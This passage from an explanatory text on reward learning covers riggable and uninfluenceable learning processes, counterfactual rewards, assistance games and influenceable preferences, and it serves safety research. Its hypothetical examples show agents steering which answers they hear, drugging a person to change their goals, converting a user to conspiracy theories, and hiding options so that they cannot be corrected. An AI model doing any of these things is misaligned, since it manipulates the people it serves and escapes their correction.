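A natural response is to use a richer answer model. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some researchers add details about human behaviour by hand, while others try to learn the model from data. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive different users are. In one synthetic test, attentiveness varied continuously, but the model allowed only two types of user. The model still found the two main clusters, one attentive and one casual.

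A richer model of how answers depend on reward can be useful without being exactly right, although a good estimate of attentiveness doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the reward. A more flexible model also gives the learner more ways to explain the same answers. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to learn both a reward function and a model of behaviour from a single data set. The learner also needs an outside restriction, such as evidence that a default doesn't affect a particular kind of question.

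Another safeguard is to set aside some queries at random and check the model's predictions on them. In the example with the cherry as a reference, twenty direct comparisons of the apple and the corn would usually expose the error, because the learner predicts that the corn will win about 17, when it would actually win about 8. The learner can also fit one reward model to chosen queries and another to random ones, and look for differences larger than chance would explain. Random queries are less efficient if the answer model is right, but they show whether the estimate depends on how the learner selected its questions. They can't reveal a bias that fits the model perfectly, such as the constant lean towards corn, and they can easily miss rare options.

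Robust estimation makes the learner slower to rule out candidate functions. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) analyses an active classifier that keeps more of them, so that it doesn't discard the best available approximation after a few surprising labels. The guarantee holds only if the approximation error is no larger than the target accuracy. If the best answer model can be wrong by 5 percentage points, for example, the guarantee doesn't cover a target of 1 point. For a pair where one option wins 95% of the time, a 5-point error in the predicted answers corresponds to an error of roughly 1 in reward, the whole difference in value between the apple and the corn.

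## Can asking change the answer, or the reward that is learned?

In regression, choosing an input doesn't change the function that the learner is estimating. An apple's weight doesn't depend on which photographs the learner asks for, or on whether the scale is accurate. The same is true in reward learning if the reward is a fixed fact about the person and the learner only estimates it. But if an agent both asks about its reward and tries to collect it, its choice of question may determine which reward function it learns. People's preferences can also change, sometimes because of what the agent does.

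### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the first problem with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The child can score 10 on the goal of becoming a banker but only 1 on becoming a doctor. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". If it wants the highest score on the goal it adopts, it will ask its mother.

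Neither answer is evidence about the right career, because the child knew both in advance. A regression learner would do the same if it chose between two scales whose readings it already knew, then treated the reading it preferred as the true weight.

To find a condition that removes this incentive, let $q$ be the probability that the agent gives to the banker reward function after hearing an answer. If the scores of 10 and 1 are fixed, the score it expects from an action $a$, such as asking the mother, is

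$$\mathbb{E}\big[10\,q + 1\,(1-q) \mid a\big] = 1 + 9\,\mathbb{E}[q \mid a].$$

Asking the mother makes $q$ equal to 1 and asking the father makes it 0, for scores of 10 and 1. The agent has no reason to steer its belief exactly when $\mathbb{E}[q \mid a]$ is the same for every action. Bayes' rule guarantees this if the answers are evidence about a fact that the agent can't change. Averaging over the possible answers $o$ gives

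$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,P(\text{banker} \mid a, o) = P(\text{banker}).$$

A forecaster who thinks rain is 30% likely can't expect a look at the barometer to raise that figure on average.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if, after any history, the agent's policy doesn't affect the average reward function the agent expects to end up with, and *riggable* otherwise. An agent with an unriggable process may still want answers. For example, if both careers are equally likely to be right, and a banker scores nothing on the doctor's goal, the child can expect a reward of 5 without an answer and 5.5 with one.

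### Choosing what is worse under every goal

Suppose asking the mother now costs 1 point, whichever goal is right:

| | Score on the banker's goal | Score on the doctor's goal | Score on the goal the child adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The child asks the mother even though doing so is worse on both goals. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never picks a policy that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. Any riggable process can lead an agent to pick such a policy if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

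Armstrong described the same problem in an earlier post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, and a reader suggested a less abstract case. Designers set up an agent so that asking permission always earns 2 more than acting without it. If the agent gives someone heroin without asking, it sees their pleasure and learns a reward of 5 for giving heroin and 7 for asking. If it asks first, the person refuses, and it learns −1 for giving heroin and 1 for asking. The agent gives the heroin without asking because that earns 5, while asking first earns only 1.

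The proof requires certainty because a good learner may choose something that looks worse on average under every reward function. Suppose a robot can either do nothing, for a return of 0, or find out which of two equally likely reward functions is right and act on it. Acting gains 2 under the right function and loses 3 under the other. The plan to find out and act therefore averages −0.5 under each function, even though it always gains 2 under the right one.

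### Learning about something the agent can't control

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the coin lands, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins. Whichever it chooses, the rewarded side is equally likely to be white or black, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent chooses to be rewarded for losing.

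They therefore define a stronger property. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment $\mu$ fixes the probability of each reward function $R$, and the agent's belief after a history $h$ is only a belief about the environment:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

Bayes' rule implies that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the child's parents always agree, asking either of them reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent says "banker" half the time, and the process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of whichever goal it hears first, so no fact about that world can determine the right goal.

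Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), compares an uninfluenceable process to a medical treatment that has no effect on any patient, and an unriggable process to one whose average effect is zero. The second treatment may still help some patients and harm others.

Armstrong's earlier posts explain why an agent might use this freedom. According to *Rigged reward learning*, an agent that can't easily learn the right values may randomise its reward function instead. For example, a child who chose a career by flipping a coin would raise their expected score from 5 to 5.5, just as if they had learned something. *Uninfluenceable agents* calls this a kind of artificial learning.

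The two properties are nevertheless closely related. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a larger set of environments, that leads to the same optimal behaviour. For the four equally likely combinations, one counterpart uses these reward functions:

- If both parents would say "banker", the reward is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. If both would say "doctor", the roles are reversed.
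- If the parents would disagree, the reward is an even mixture of the two.

After the mother says "banker", the average of the two remaining possibilities is exactly the banker's reward, as before. But these possibilities include penalising the child for being a good doctor, which nobody had suggested. The theorem shows that the behaviour is consistent with learning about some fixed fact, but that fact need not be about what anyone wants.

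Learning more about one parent can also upset the balance between them, as Armstrong explains in *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021). Suppose the child finds its mother's diary and learns that she would say "banker", while its father remains equally likely to say either. Asking her now has an expected score of 10 and asking him 5.5, so the child has a reason to choose her. If the child could find the diary, the process was therefore never unriggable. If one underlying fact determined both answers, the diary would change the child's expectations about both parents equally.

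### Asking what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent has to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write the reward itself. If it has to maximise the reward that the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, tampering with the envelope gains it nothing. In general, the designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$ and defines the right reward as the one the agent would have learned by following it:

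$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h).$$

They tested this on a small grid with money to the north of the agent, a stethoscope to the south, its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. The money is worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope 1 to a doctor, and every move costs 0.1. The default policy goes straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. An agent that asks nobody treats both goals as equally likely.

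| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's behaviour | Score it expects | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
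| Always the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first two rows, the agent knows in advance what both parents would say. In the first row, it still makes a pointless trip because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids a question because it would dislike the answer. The loss in the third row depends on the designer's decision that the mother is right, so a designer who trusted both parents equally would count it differently.

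Under the counterfactual method, the agent must predict answers that nobody gives, and the designer must define what counts as asking a parent. The method also limits later corrections. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance.

### Acting on the current estimate

A reader of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* proposed a simpler remedy, in which the agent chooses each action by its current estimate of the reward function and updates the estimate only afterwards. The child would then judge a visit to its mother by its current uncertainty about its goal, not by the goal it would adopt there. The reader thought Christiano and colleagues' system already worked this way.

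This removes the agent's incentive to learn as well as its incentive to seek a convenient answer. In the last row of the table, an agent that maximised its current 50–50 estimate would go straight for the money, and its true score would average 4.9 instead of 5.2. In the earlier choice between a known route and one past a strange fruit, where a reliable answer was worth 1.5, it would take the known route without asking. Something else has to decide when to ask, as in Christiano and colleagues' system, which sent queries separately from the policy's choices.

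An agent that plans ahead could have a reason to avoid asking questions. The money is worth 5 and the stethoscope 0.5 under its 50–50 estimate, so it would count hearing "doctor" and switching to the stethoscope as a loss of 4.5. To prevent this, the designer has to make the agent plan as if its estimate would never change.

Armstrong replied that the current estimate still depends on the agent's own earlier actions. An agent that accidentally pleases or misleads its respondent may then pursue the wrong goal. The remedy seems useful for a system with a separate schedule of questions, but it doesn't make the answers reliable.

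### Asking and acting as one problem

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a formulation that keeps the incentive to learn, now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$. The parameter is drawn at random at the start, only the person sees it, and neither of them can change it. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it based on what the person does.

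The robot's score depends on the true $\theta$, not on what it believes. If it knew in advance that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", neither answer would change its belief, so it would have no reason to ask. An informative answer is worth asking for because it leads to better actions.

Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that using a single policy for both learning and acting is better than the two-stage programme of Leike and colleagues. Suppose the food-gathering robot has reached the cherry and doesn't know whether its owner prefers the apple or the corn. The preferred food is worth 3 and the other 2, and the owner will be back in two moves. Guessing returns 2.5 on average. If each move of delay reduces the return by 0.2, the robot waits for the answer, which returns 2.6. If each move reduces it by 0.3, waiting returns only 2.4, so the robot guesses. If it is still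 two moves from the cherry, it can walk there while the owner is away and lose no time. It never asks about the pear, which neither route passes.

The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Acting alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this as an expert demonstration would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

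Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour when teaching. An answer model in which each action is an attempt to maximise immediate reward would then be wrong about what they are doing.

### What assistance games require

Solving an assistance game takes much more computation than fitting a reward model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, the kind of planning problem that Boutilier used for interviews. Solving it is exponentially easier than solving the general problem of two agents with private information, but the planner must still decide what a person would do under every possible reward function. With four possible moves and ten reward functions, there are about a million ways to assign a move to each reward function at each step, and with twenty reward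 functions there are about a trillion.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by using the fact that the person already knows the reward. But in 2025, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues still observed in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings. Larger settings require both planning under uncertainty and an accurate model of the user.

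Two papers from July 2026 make progress on special cases. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify games in which the person's first action can reveal the goal, so the rest of the game can be solved exactly. The person chooses between actions that are equally good for the task but mean different things to a robot that expects to be taught. The paper tests the method on a simple block-building task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient, near-optimal algorithms for repeated games, but the person has to follow one of the algorithms too.

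The assumptions about people are harder to relax. The basic game assumes that the person knows $\theta$, but Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) that people are often still learning what they want. Someone who has never tasted corn may choose it to find out whether they like it, and the robot may mistake this choice for a preference.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines how people's mistakes can also give a robot a reason to hide things from them. Suppose the robot already knows that the apple is worth 3 and the corn 2, but the person follows the Bradley-Terry model and picks the corn 27% of the time. Hiding the corn would raise the person's average return from 2.73 to 3. But if the robot is wrong about the reward, hiding the corn also keeps the person from correcting it.

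Armstrong's post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* (2018) argues that manipulation can return in another form. Suppose the robot can make a person pursue a different goal from then on, for example by drugging them. If the robot assumes that people always know their reward, it may infer a compound reward function that favours one goal if it leaves the person alone and another if it drugs them. The robot will then drug the person if the second goal is easier to satisfy, even though it is only updating its belief about $\theta$, as the rules require.

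The robot can't change $\theta$ within an assistance game, so a defender of these games can correctly reply that it has learned the wrong reward, not rigged the learning process. But the person is no safer, so the guarantee protects them only to the extent that the assumed link between $\theta$ and behaviour is accurate.

### When the preferences themselves change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the reward is fixed. In its model, $\theta$ is the person's current state of mind, and the system's actions can change it. The same step can then have a different reward before and after the change, so someone has to decide which reward to use.

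In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob gives the first showing a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he gives each later showing 100. If each step is scored by Bob's opinion at the time, the total reward is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert him.

Shortening the planning horizon isn't a general solution. It prevents slow forms of influence, but it also hides long-term costs. A system that plans one step ahead will choose clickbait, for example, because it ignores the trust it will lose later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each:

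| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each step | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Can lock in preferences they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have been without the system | Gives up on helping them improve beyond that |
| The person at each step, but the system may not influence them | Often permits only inaction |
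| The person at each step, but the system may not plan ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One state of mind that the designer picks | Requires the designer to know which is right |
| Every possible state of mind, none of which may prefer inaction | Often permits only inaction |

They compare the first objective to recommender systems trained on clicks, and the second to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people judge a reply after reading it. Reward modelling can resemble the third if the system learns a person's reward function once and then optimises it for a long time. Retraining may not help, because someone the system has already influenced may endorse the result.

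Using the person's initial evaluation doesn't remove the incentive to influence them either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants to become a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step as a poet would be worth −10 by his new standards.

The right choice may also depend on facts that the reward numbers don't include. Suppose a person values the strange fruit at −1 a serving at first, but would value it at 4 after three servings. Over ten meals, the fruit totals 25 if each serving is scored by the person's opinion at the time, and −10 if every serving is scored by their initial opinion. Corn, at 2 a meal, totals 20. These numbers could describe an acquired taste or an addiction. Carroll and colleagues' last objective would reject the fruit in both cases, because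 the person initially prefers corn.

They think acceptable compromises may still be possible, since people often manage to help friends whose wishes change. The robot could ask the person whether they want to acquire the taste, but the answer may depend on whether the robot asks before the first serving or after the third.
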